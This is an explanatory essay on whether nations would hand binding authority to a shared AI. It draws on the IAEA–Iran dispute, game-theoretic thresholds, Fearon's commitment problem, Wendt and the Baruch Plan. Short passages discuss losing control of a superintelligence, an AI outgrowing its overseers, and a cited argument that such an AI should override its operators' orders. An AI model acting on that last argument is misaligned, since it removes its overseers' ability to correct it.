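# Whether nations would hand authority to an AI that governs for everyone's benefit

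## What it would mean for a country to hand decisions to a shared AI

States have long let common institutions make some decisions for them. International courts settle some of their boundary disputes, inspectors check their reactors, and the European Union sets trade policy for its members. An artificial intelligence system could in principle do part of this work. It would be a shared AI if several states agreed to treat its output as binding, or as the accepted basis for a binding decision. No state has yet agreed to this. Whether any would, and whether the most powerful would, is a question for research on international relations and nationalism as much as for research on AI.

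What a state gives up depends on which part of a decision it hands over. The parts are easy to see in a current dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, because different bodies handle them.

### One dispute, four degrees of delegation

Iran has agreed by treaty to use its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-backed inspectorate, check that it does. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and the agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 31 May 2025 it sent its member states a damning report. On 12 June its 35-nation board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted "non-compliance", according to Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. Iran immediately responded that it would build a new enrichment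 plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility after* (2025).

The IAEA board took another fifteen months and another resolution to report the breach to the UN Security Council. The resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council can impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged punishment unlikely for that reason. The following week, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, which received 11 votes in favour and two abstentions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*).

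At the lowest degree of authority, an AI system in this process would only *advise*. It would read satellite images and inspectors' notes, suggest which sites to visit, and estimate how plausible Iran's explanations are. No one would have to follow its advice. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008), which sorts the powers states grant to international bodies, treats research and advice as non-binding by definition, though a treaty may oblige governments to discuss them.

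At the next degree, the AI *establishes facts*. The parties agree beforehand that its finding, for example that the traces at a given site came from undeclared material, goes into the record and that no government may reopen it. They can still argue about what follows from the finding. But they have already given up a good deal of authority, because in many treaty disputes everybody knows what the text requires and the parties disagree about what happened.

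An AI that *judges* applies the treaty to those facts and declares whether Iran broke it. A board of governments in Vienna now does this by vote, so a judging AI would replace diplomats, whereas a fact-finding AI would replace inspectors. Bradley and Kelley observe that some monitoring bodies may only collect and circulate information, while others may also declare a state in or out of compliance. But a government that agreed only to fact-finding could still get something close to judgment, since a finding of "undeclared enrichment at this site" leaves little to judge.

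At the highest degree, the AI *decides*. It picks the penalty, and banks freeze assets and ports turn ships away without any further vote. It can also make new rules that bind the parties. In the Iranian case, Russia and China used their vetoes to keep the power to decide for themselves.

States do not always delegate less often as the degree of delegation rises. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a large set of agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settling of disputes. States seem fairly willing to let others judge their disputes, but they are much warier of letting others enforce the judgments. The Security Council can in theory enforce the rulings of the International Court of Justice, but it had never done so when Bradley and Kelley wrote.

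How much authority a state gives up to a shared AI depends on both how much of a decision the AI makes and how legally binding its output is, and the two can vary separately. An AI that issues only advisory rulings takes less from a state than a fact-finding AI whose findings automatically trigger sanctions.

### Sovereignty, delegation and the hegemon

*Sovereignty* is a state's recognised right to make the final decisions within its territory and about its own defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry gives the core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. It distinguishes authority from power, defining authority as a right to command that others acknowledge as legitimate. If governments obeyed an AI only because they could not switch it off, it would have power over them but no authority, and their obedience would not be evidence of consent.

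A state can also be sovereign over some matters and not others. According to the encyclopedia, members of the European Union remain sovereign over defence but run currency and trade policy jointly with EU authorities. A state could similarly give a shared AI authority over one matter and keep authority over the rest.

*Delegation* means that a state gives another body the power to make a decision, within stated limits. A treaty in which governments only promise to behave in certain ways delegates nothing unless it also creates a body with the authority to act. Bradley and Kelley reserve "international delegation" for grants by two or more states, but a single government that lets its own AI system decide who receives a benefit has also delegated, in the ordinary sense. A *common authority* is any body, human or artificial, whose decisions bind several states, and a *shared AI* is an AI system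 that serves as a common authority or does part of the work of one.

A *hegemon*, a state strong enough to shape the rules that other states live by, has usually delegated less authority than it appears to have. The UN Security Council can bind an ordinary member over that member's objection, but not one of its five permanent members. In Bradley and Kelley's analysis, the permanent members have delegated little to the Council beyond the power to authorise certain acts, such as some uses of force. If no state could veto a shared AI's decisions, the strongest states would have to accept being bound over their objections, which the UN Charter does not require of them. They are not obviously inclined to accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the international relations scholar Roland Paris, who sees older ideas of sovereignty, with less respect for the legal equality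 of states, returning in Russia, China and the United States.

### Rules about AI and rule by AI

Most of what diplomats call AI governance consists of rules that people write about AI, rather than decisions made by AI. According to a Council of Europe count cited in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), international organisations launched 166 regulatory initiatives on AI between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154.

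Rule *by* AI means using AI to govern people. National governments have tried it, sometimes with bad results. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was meant to catch mistaken social security payments, issued 400,000 wrongful debts that the government had to rescind. A Dutch algorithm led to wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty and, as Tallberg and colleagues recount, brought down the government.

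A state can accept international rules on AI but refuse to let an AI make decisions for it, or the reverse. One government might sign a strict treaty on autonomous weapons but never let software judge whether it had kept the treaty. Another might fight every international restriction on its AI companies but willingly let an AI divide fishing quotas with its neighbours. A country's signature on a declaration about responsible AI is therefore weak evidence of what it would let an AI decide.

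### Interest and identity

Governments and peoples might resist a shared AI for two quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched.

One reason a country might refuse to hand decisions to a shared AI is its interest in power, security and wealth. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes governments that want domestic control over the data, computing power, talent and energy behind their AI. He dislikes this trend but expects it to continue, because the more AI matters to national power, the more any dependence on foreigners looks like a strategic vulnerability. One of his examples is Canada, which has grown sceptical about buying F-35 fighter jets that the United States would maintain, out of worry that the United States could ground them. If a close ally hesitates over maintenance contracts, a rival would presumably be more reluctant to accept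 an AI that rules on its conduct.

When a country objects to a shared AI out of self-interest, the other parties can usually win its agreement. They can offer it a share in running the system, a veto, or money.

The other reason is identity, a people's wish to be ruled by its own members. *Nationalism* is the belief that one's nation should govern itself and that its interests and identity come first. In the opening chapter of *Nations and Nationalism*, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner defined it more narrowly, as the principle that "the political and the national unit should be congruent". States can violate this principle in several ways, such as by leaving some members of the nation outside the border. Gellner thought nationalists find it especially intolerable when their rulers belong to a different nation from most of the people they rule. His definition doesn't consider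 how well those rulers govern.

If a shared AI divided a river's water between two countries and both grew richer every year under its rulings, neither would have a material reason to complain. A nationalist in either country could still object that his people no longer made the decisions about their own river. A larger payment would not address this, because his objection isn't about the amount of water.

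There is a decent case that an AI would not count as a foreign ruler. It has no nation, so Gellner's worst violation does not strictly occur, and two neighbours who distrust each other sometimes prefer an umpire who belongs to neither. But Gellner also offers two makeshift definitions of a nation, neither of which he considered adequate, and an AI does poorly on both. On the first, people share a nation when they recognise each other as fellow members with mutual rights and duties. Nobody so far extends that recognition to a machine, so it would be an outsider everywhere. On the second, people share a nation when they share a culture. Frazier notes that English dominates the data AI systems learn from and that the systems work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi, so a Thai voter could reasonably suspect that the AI was not really nationless.

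Gellner's account also suggests that nations might tolerate some outside rule. He set no threshold at which foreigners in government become offensive, and he allowed that the occasional foreigner, even in a ruling family, does not breach the nationalist principle. By analogy, people might barely notice an AI that only advises but revolt against one that sets penalties. Gellner also insisted that nations are contingent products of history, so resentment of outside rule could weaken over time. But he also remarked that national sentiment might lose much of its political force if nationalists noticed the wrongs their nation commits as keenly as the wrongs it suffers. If he was right, even a perfectly impartial AI could face accusations of bias from every side.

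In practice the two reasons, identity and interest, are mixed together. When the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council, Iran's mission invoked both in one sentence, accusing the United States of wanting to force "the great Iranian nation" into surrender and "to plunder its oil", in a statement carried by The Straits Times. A government also has some incentive to present a fear for its own power as an insult to the nation, because that will probably win more support at home. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a better offer would change the government's mind.

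### Trust in the machine, its makers and the other states

A state that accepts a shared AI has to trust the AI, the people who train and run it, and the other states that must keep to the agreement. Any of the three could be unreliable even if the other two are not.

Trusting the machine means trusting it to get things right and follow its instructions. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in this respect, producing incorrect debts without any interference from a foreign adversary. Engineers can at least test for such errors.

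The AI's makers pose a separate problem, because whoever controls its training, instructions and updates can bias an otherwise excellent system. Human inspectors are already suspected of bias. The IAEA (2025) board resolution commended the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the agency's staff. Iran's mission called the same agency's reporting "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced", in a post quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). If an AI replaced the inspectors and did well in tests that Iran had helped to design, the charge of being semi-technical might weaken, but the charge of political influence would shift to the company or committee that had trained the AI.

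Any government considering whether to open its sites to a fact-finder will also ask what other states might do with the facts. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the board's June 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined in, though the timing does not show that the finding caused the strikes. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, when the Security Council met on the referral, Iran's representative complained of a "double standard" that shielded the aggressor, a complaint that a more accurate AI would not resolve.

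The distrust is mutual. Since the strikes, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency cannot verify what happened to some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that a weapon needs. An AI without access to those sites would be in much the same position as the inspectors, because its intelligence would help only with the evidence it had, and a state that wants to hide something starts by withholding evidence.

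### What people expect, and what could count as evidence

Some observers think states will never consent, because a government that gives up final authority over its own security may be unable to get it back. Others expect states to consent once the danger of going without such an AI becomes great enough, and this expectation underlies proposals for an "AI Nanny" that rival powers would build and govern together. Some predict that states will instead drift into handing over authority, as ministries and international agencies rely on AI advice until they rarely overrule it. Still others think states should not consent however good the AI is, because a people has a claim to govern itself even if it makes mistakes.

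The first and third positions could both turn out true, because drift needs no consent in the full sense. International bodies often have the legal power to pass their authority on to others, which Bradley and Kelley call redelegation. An agency might therefore bring an AI into its fact-finding under powers that governments had granted to its human staff, without a vote in any parliament.

No state has handed binding authority to a shared AI, so all the evidence is indirect. The closest precedents are cases where governments, with real stakes, gave powers to human institutions, refused to give them, or took them back. Koremenos's figure shows that states often delegate, which is some evidence against the claim that they would never hand authority to an AI. That evidence is weaker because the figure counts a minor customs treaty the same as one on nuclear weapons.

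When governments use AI at home, they rely on a machine but not on a foreign partner. Tests can measure whether AI systems favour some nations over others, which is relevant to trust in the machine but hardly to trust in other states. Surveys and experiments with citizens address the question of identity directly, but they ask people about a situation they have never been in. Official statements, including current American and Chinese policy on AI, show what governments want others to believe about their intentions, which can change with an election or a crisis.

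In theory, it would be rational for a state to accept a shared AI's authority if refusing is dangerous, the AI's conduct can be checked, no rival controls it, the decision can be reversed, the strongest states also gain, and the public at home accepts. Even if all six conditions were met, consent would be reasonable but not certain, because states sometimes refuse bargains that would have served them. Most of this evidence doesn't bear on the claim that states ought not to consent, since someone who holds that view can grant that every government would sign and still think they were wrong to.

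## When it would be rational for a state to accept

Suppose several countries consider letting a shared AI police a ban on some dangerous weapon. The AI would inspect their military sites and could order any member to close one. Each government has to decide whether to join before it knows how the AI will use that power, but it can work out how confident in the AI it would need to be to join.

### The confidence a state needs

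Let B be what the state gains by joining if the shared AI acts as promised. B might consist of safety from the weapon, plus the money the state would have spent on an arms race. Let V, the *outside option*, be what the state can expect if it refuses and keeps control.

The shared AI might also fail. It could misread the evidence, its makers could have built in a bias, or other members could use it to disarm a rival. If the state leaves in time, it pays a cost c, because it has to rebuild its defences and may lose some trade. If it cannot leave, or notices the failure too late, it suffers a much larger loss L that no one can undo. With r as the chance that leaving works, the expected loss from failure is

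F = r·c + (1 − r)·L

A state with confidence p that the AI will act as promised can expect p·B − (1 − p)·F from joining. It should accept if this is at least V, which gives a threshold for p:

p ≥ (V + F) / (B + F)

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real state, so the numbers are illustrative. Let B = 10, L = 100 and c = 5, and suppose an ordinary state's outside option is worth V = 2. If the state can never leave (r = 0), F is 100 and it should accept only if it is at least 93% confident. If leaving works nine times in ten (r = 0.9), F falls to 14.5 and the threshold falls to 67%.

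A hegemon does better on its own. With V = 7, it needs 97% confidence in the AI to accept if it can never leave, and 88% if leaving works nine times in ten. It can therefore rationally refuse an offer that its neighbours rationally accept, even if it trusts the AI as much as they do.

This changes if refusing is dangerous. Suppose a hegemon that refuses has a 5% chance of losing 100, perhaps in a great war that the shared AI would have prevented. Its outside option is then 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 100 = 1.65, and its threshold (with r = 0.9) drops from 88% to 66%. The effect would be weaker if joining left some of the danger in place, because B would then be smaller too.

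The exit right also makes a ban less protective, because if one state can leave, its rivals usually can too. If this cuts B from 10 to 6, the ordinary state's threshold rises from 67% to 80%, which is still below the 93% it would need with no exit at all. But the hegemon, whose outside option is worth 7, should now refuse however much it trusts the AI. In this example, a hegemon that worried mainly about other states leaving would have more reason to sign a treaty that nobody could quit.

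| Situation (L = 100, c = 5) | B | V | r | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state, no exit | 10 | 2 | 0 | 93% |
| Ordinary state, exit usually works | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Hegemon, no exit | 10 | 7 | 0 | 97% |
| Hegemon, exit usually works | 10 | 7 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Hegemon, refusal dangerous | 10 | 1.65 | 0.9 | 66% |
| Ordinary state, others may leave too | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 80% |
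| Hegemon, others may leave too | 6 | 7 | 0.9 | Refuse at any confidence |

Even 67% is harder to reach than it looks, because p is the probability that the machine, its makers and the other members can all be trusted. If these three conditions are independent, the state would have to be about 88% confident in each to be 67% confident in all of them.

### Promises and shifting power

How much a state can trust the other members depends on whether they will still want to keep the agreement later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*, which is that a party cannot guarantee it will keep a promise once its power or interests change.

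Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings, which often make people more honest in business, do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly once may not live to retaliate.

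A similar problem arises when one state is growing stronger. In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value, such as territory, each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole prize is worth 1 a year and that each state values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today, so that owning the prize forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on, and a war would do it damage worth 2. If it attacks now, it can expect 6 − 2 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can at most give it the whole prize this year. From next year on, the rising state will leave it only 0.1 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

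Both states would have preferred a deal in which the rising state promised to stay generous, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The problem remains even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy.

A country that pulled ahead in AI would be in the rising state's position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds a superintelligence, an AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war.

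Perhaps the best argument for a shared AI with real powers is that it could enforce agreements. This would solve the commitment problem among states by letting the leading country make promises that others could believe. But it could also create a commitment problem between states and the AI. An AI strong enough to restrain the leading country might grow stronger over time, and then nobody could hold it, or the people who ran it, to their promises.

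Fearon mentions that a rising state can partly remedy this by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory, for example, sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. With AI, the leading state could put part of its computing hardware under joint control before the shared AI starts work.

Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. Two states could avoid a war by using a weighted lottery to settle who gets the prize, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. The same reasoning applies if a government objects that final authority is indivisible because either the AI decides or the government does. States could hand over authority to a shared AI for a trial period, or for one subject at a time, but whoever controls the AI at the end of the trial might refuse to give the authority back.

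### Relative gains and sovereignty costs

B is harder to estimate if a state also cares how much its partners gain. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in the late 1980s that states worry about partners who gain more from cooperation than they do, because a partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, the value of a deal to a state is its own gain minus k times how much more its partner gains, where k is high for old adversaries and low for close allies. If a hegemon gains 10 from the shared AI, a rival gains 16 and k is 0.5, the deal is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 to the hegemon. That equals its outside option in the example above, so the hegemon would need to be 100% confident to accept.

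Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a partner's lead when the partner could use it to attack them, and need not value relative gains for their own sake. If war would be too damaging to be a serious option, they can safely take the larger absolute gain. On this view, k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, should be close to zero for a shared AI that divides fish stocks between two countries, and high for one that teaches both of them to build better weapons.

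*Sovereignty costs*, a term from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, reduce B further. They are what a state loses by giving up authority over its own affairs, even if the recipient uses that authority well. They are small for technical matters such as shipping codes, and large where an agreement affects a government's relations with its own citizens or territory. If they came to 2 in our example, the ordinary state's gain would fall from 10 to 8 and its threshold would rise from 67% to 73%.

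States can give up less authority by choosing weaker legal forms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) applies Abbott and Snidal's distinction between hard and soft law to an international AI agency. Hard law imposes binding obligations that are precise, or that a court can make precise, and gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce them. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these points, and it makes promises less credible because breaking them has milder consequences. A government that negotiates a vague, non-binding role for a shared AI keeps more of its authority, but so does every other member, including the ones it wanted the AI to restrain.

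### Why the strongest might bind themselves

Leading states have sometimes accepted limits on their power, so these deductions may not settle the matter even for a hegemon, which already has a good outside option. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied what the winners of major wars did with their dominance. He argued that a leading state may practise *strategic restraint*, accepting institutions that limit what it can do in return for weaker states' agreement to rules it largely designed. Weaker states then fear the leader less and need less coercion, and the rules may keep serving the leader after its dominance fades. His main example of success is the order that the United States built after 1945.

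A hegemon that expects to decline should include its future prospects when it estimates V. Suppose its outside option is worth 7 now but will be worth 2 in twenty years, and it gives both periods equal weight. Its average outside option is 4.5, and its threshold falls from 88% to 78%. The same reasoning gives a rising hegemon a reason to refuse. If its leaders think AI will make their lead permanent, they will expect their outside option to improve every year they wait. They could still offer to share control, as the United States offered to do with atomic energy in 1946, but their rivals would question their motives.

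Even in the postwar order it led, the United States kept a veto in the Security Council. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) expects similar resistance with AI, because the states that lead in the technology may be the most averse to regulating it globally. The paper also argues that an institution is unlikely to have both strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed many legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Similarly, if a shared AI were weakened until a dominant state agreed to join, the other members could gain too little to justify the risk.

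### How dangerous refusal is

In the worked example, a 5% chance of disaster was enough to bring a hegemon's threshold below an ordinary state's. Whether great powers should accept therefore depends largely on whether they really face such a danger if they refuse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they do, at least if they race to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make. The first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this. In that case, they argue, a race is likely to destroy what it is meant to protect:

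- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the race was so close that the rival still hoped to win.
- An AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The very rapid progress that such an advantage requires would also leave them little time to learn how to control it.
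- Even an obedient superintelligence would give a few officials or executives enormous power over their own country. A successful coup would become much more likely.

They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table fits this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.)

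With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This explains why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on how much a leader thinks he would gain by winning. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, he would need to think his rival was at least 50% likely to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, he would race whatever his rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

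The argument therefore applies to real governments only if their leaders share this estimate of the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, and say that they do not argue for this. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI, so at least some official advisers saw an advantage in getting there first without drawing the same conclusion about the danger.

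A leader can believe the danger is fairly high and still race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally fatal to the state will build one, although humanity as a whole might prefer that it did not.

Fearon's work gives another reason for doubt. He considered it farfetched that two states in a trust dilemma, which political scientists call a stag hunt, would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. If the United States and China both saw AI as a trust dilemma, they should find it fairly easy to stop racing. A long race would be evidence that at least one of them sees it differently, or suspects that the other does.

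Talking will not easily remove that suspicion. A government that hoped to win would also have reason to warn of the danger, since its rival might then slow down. Fearon found that statements that require no sacrifice often change nothing. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government that closed one of its own large data centres would be easier to believe.

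Katzke and Futerman want a treaty under which nobody builds a superintelligence, and such a treaty need not give authority to any AI. If it worked, states could refuse a shared AI more safely and would have less reason to accept one. A shared AI could still help verify the treaty, but it would need much less authority for that than for governing.

### Six conditions for rational trust

The terms of the calculation and the theories behind them suggest what would have to be true for a state to rationally trust a shared AI.

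1. *Refusal is dangerous.* Danger lowers the outside option, which matters most for a hegemon. Leaders have to believe in the danger, and joining has to reduce it.

2. *States can check conduct.* Checks on the AI and on the other members give a state grounds for confidence, and they help it to notice a failure while it can still leave. But inspections can expose military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, see this as the main reason why arms control is so rare. An ideal inspector would report whether a state had complied and nothing else. An AI might come closer to this than a human team if it could discard everything else it had seen, though members would then need a way to check that it had done so.

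3. *No rival controls the system.* A state that joined an AI under a rival's secret control would be handing its defence to an enemy, so L would be close to the worst loss it could suffer. Control need not mean hacking. Cihon and colleagues note that a single central institution can be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one target.

4. *There is a way back.* A large r and a small c bring the threshold down. Legal permission to leave is not enough if a country no longer has the staff, data and weapons to manage by itself. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than having many overlapping ones, and they suggest periodic renegotiation or rules that expire unless members renew them. These devices help only if they do not make it too easy for everyone else to leave.

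5. *The strongest also gain.* A hegemon's gain has to exceed its outside option, after allowing for what its rivals gain and the authority it gives up. If it stays out, the shared AI will not bind the state whose power most worries the others.

6. *The public at home accepts.* A government that joins against the wishes of its people may lose the next election, and its successor may withdraw. Foreign partners know this, so public opposition in one country reduces what all the others can expect to gain.

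These conditions can offset one another. For example, greater danger outside the arrangement can make up for a weaker right to leave it. But if a failure would be catastrophic and permanent, the threshold rises close to 100%, and almost no gain can lower it.

The sixth condition also differs from the rest because a state's public might refuse to join even if it agreed that joining would make it safer and richer.

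### The wish to rule oneself

So far, the state in the calculation has cared only about results. People also care about who makes the decisions, as in the earlier example of two countries that share a river. They may want to debate and make their own laws and correct their own mistakes, even if a shared AI would have made fewer.

One response is to assign a value to self-rule and add its loss to the sovereignty costs. This works for a people willing to trade some self-rule for safety, but not for one that believes it has a right to govern itself, because no gain would be large enough. A better response might be that a people that votes to delegate a decision, and can take it back, is still ruling itself, just as someone who hands a friend the car keys before a party has not lost his freedom. But this defence weakens as the decision becomes harder to take back, and it barely applies to citizens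 born after the vote.

Philosophers have long raised related worries about a world state. Immanuel Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government rules more territory, so a universal monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom.

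Their warnings about a world state apply to a shared AI only if it has wide powers, which an AI that judged fishing disputes would not have. If a shared AI could enforce its decisions everywhere, Kant's prediction might be too optimistic. Despots have always depended on soldiers and officials, and despotisms fall partly because these people can refuse to obey. An AI that did their work might never refuse. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about power within one country. They say a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' orders, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

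The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, disagrees with Kant about where history is heading. He guesses that a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, will emerge within 100 to 200 years. In his theory, individuals and nations want recognition from others and fight until they get it, while competition between states makes weapons more destructive until war is too destructive to be worth fighting. He therefore expects states to move from general hostility to respecting each other's sovereignty, then to settling disputes without war, then to defending one another, and finally to forming a common state.

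Wendt thinks states will not stop at mutual defence, because any member could still leave, rearm and start killing again. He regards the right to leave as a source of instability, but in the calculation above it makes a cautious state willing to join. Both can be true, which is a problem for anyone designing a shared AI, because the same right that persuades states to join may keep the arrangement from lasting.

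He answered the charge of despotism at more length in a lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015). His world state would control only violence and leave taxes, schools and culture to individual countries, which could even keep their own armies. He expects it to grow slowly and by consent, much as the European Union did, and he thinks states would insist on checks and balances before joining. He thinks India shows that a democracy can work with more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. He considers the present system the worst kind of despotism, because a state can decide to kill foreigners who have no say in the matter.

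The argument about consent is weaker than it sounds because Wendt assumes that liberal democracy will have spread across the world before the final step. Only democracies have an obvious reason to insist on democratic checks. If states had to set up a common authority now, some of the governments involved would be authoritarian, and they might want checks that protected governments from each other but not citizens from governments.

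Wendt's more serious challenge is to the idea of self-rule itself. If a people has a right to govern itself, someone has to say who belongs to it, and no vote could settle that without first deciding who may vote. In practice, the answer comes from history, language or ethnicity. Canadians cannot vote in American elections, although American decisions affect them deeply. So if self-rule means having a say over the power that affects you, national borders limit it. This is a strong argument against treating the nation as the only legitimate place for decisions. But it supports giving everyone a vote, and a shared AI would not necessarily give anyone a vote. At most, the argument would justify an AI working for a common authority that people everywhere could hold to account.

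Wendt concedes that great powers, above all the United States, would resist a world state because they have the most to lose, and that no one could force them to join. He hopes that Americans will eventually want recognition that others give freely, which they cannot obtain by threats. That hope is a rather weak basis for calling a world state inevitable. Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little apart from death lies beyond human free will and social construction, and he sees no reason to make an exception for a world state.

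An AI that governed well could also meet resistance from people who felt unrecognised. Wendt argues that if a conqueror united the world without recognising its peoples as full members, they would eventually try to break away, even if they had accepted the conqueror's rule as legitimate for some time. People might likewise resist a shared AI that applied the same rules to every nation, if they wanted recognition from one another and did not accept equal treatment by a machine as a substitute.

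## The Baruch Plan: the American offer to place atomic energy under international control

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a proposal called the Baruch Plan. An international authority would run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, including the United States, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Dominant powers have rarely proposed such tight limits on their own defence. The Soviet Union refused, and historians still disagree about whether the American government wanted the Soviets to accept.

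### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to keep atomic energy peaceful. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee passed the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked and led the drafting. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

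The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with plants it was allowed to have. The report therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, its refineries and every plant with a military use. This would make the inspectors' job simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone but the Authority would be an "unambiguous danger signal", as Bernard Baruch later put it in a speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

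The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants across many countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. This gave members something like a way to take back the control they had given up, although each would recover only the plants on its own soil.

Part of the scheme relied on giving countries "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the main study of what the episode might teach about AI, point out that denaturing does not work. Scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and by June Baruch was telling the Commission that the public had probably overestimated it.

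### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, added punishments that no veto could block, and wanted a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, to be one of the first steps.

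On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage all plants that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. National laboratories and some power stations could operate under its licence, with fuel leased from it. Its staff would have free access to inspect them and to look for uranium and thorium. Baruch also wanted the authority to know more about atomic energy than any government, because otherwise it might not recognise a violation.

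Baruch spent much of the speech on the Security Council veto, which he wanted to abolish for atomic violations. He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

Several critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. This seems right, since a vote there would not have made it any easier to fight the Soviet Union. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to trade that demand away.

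### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

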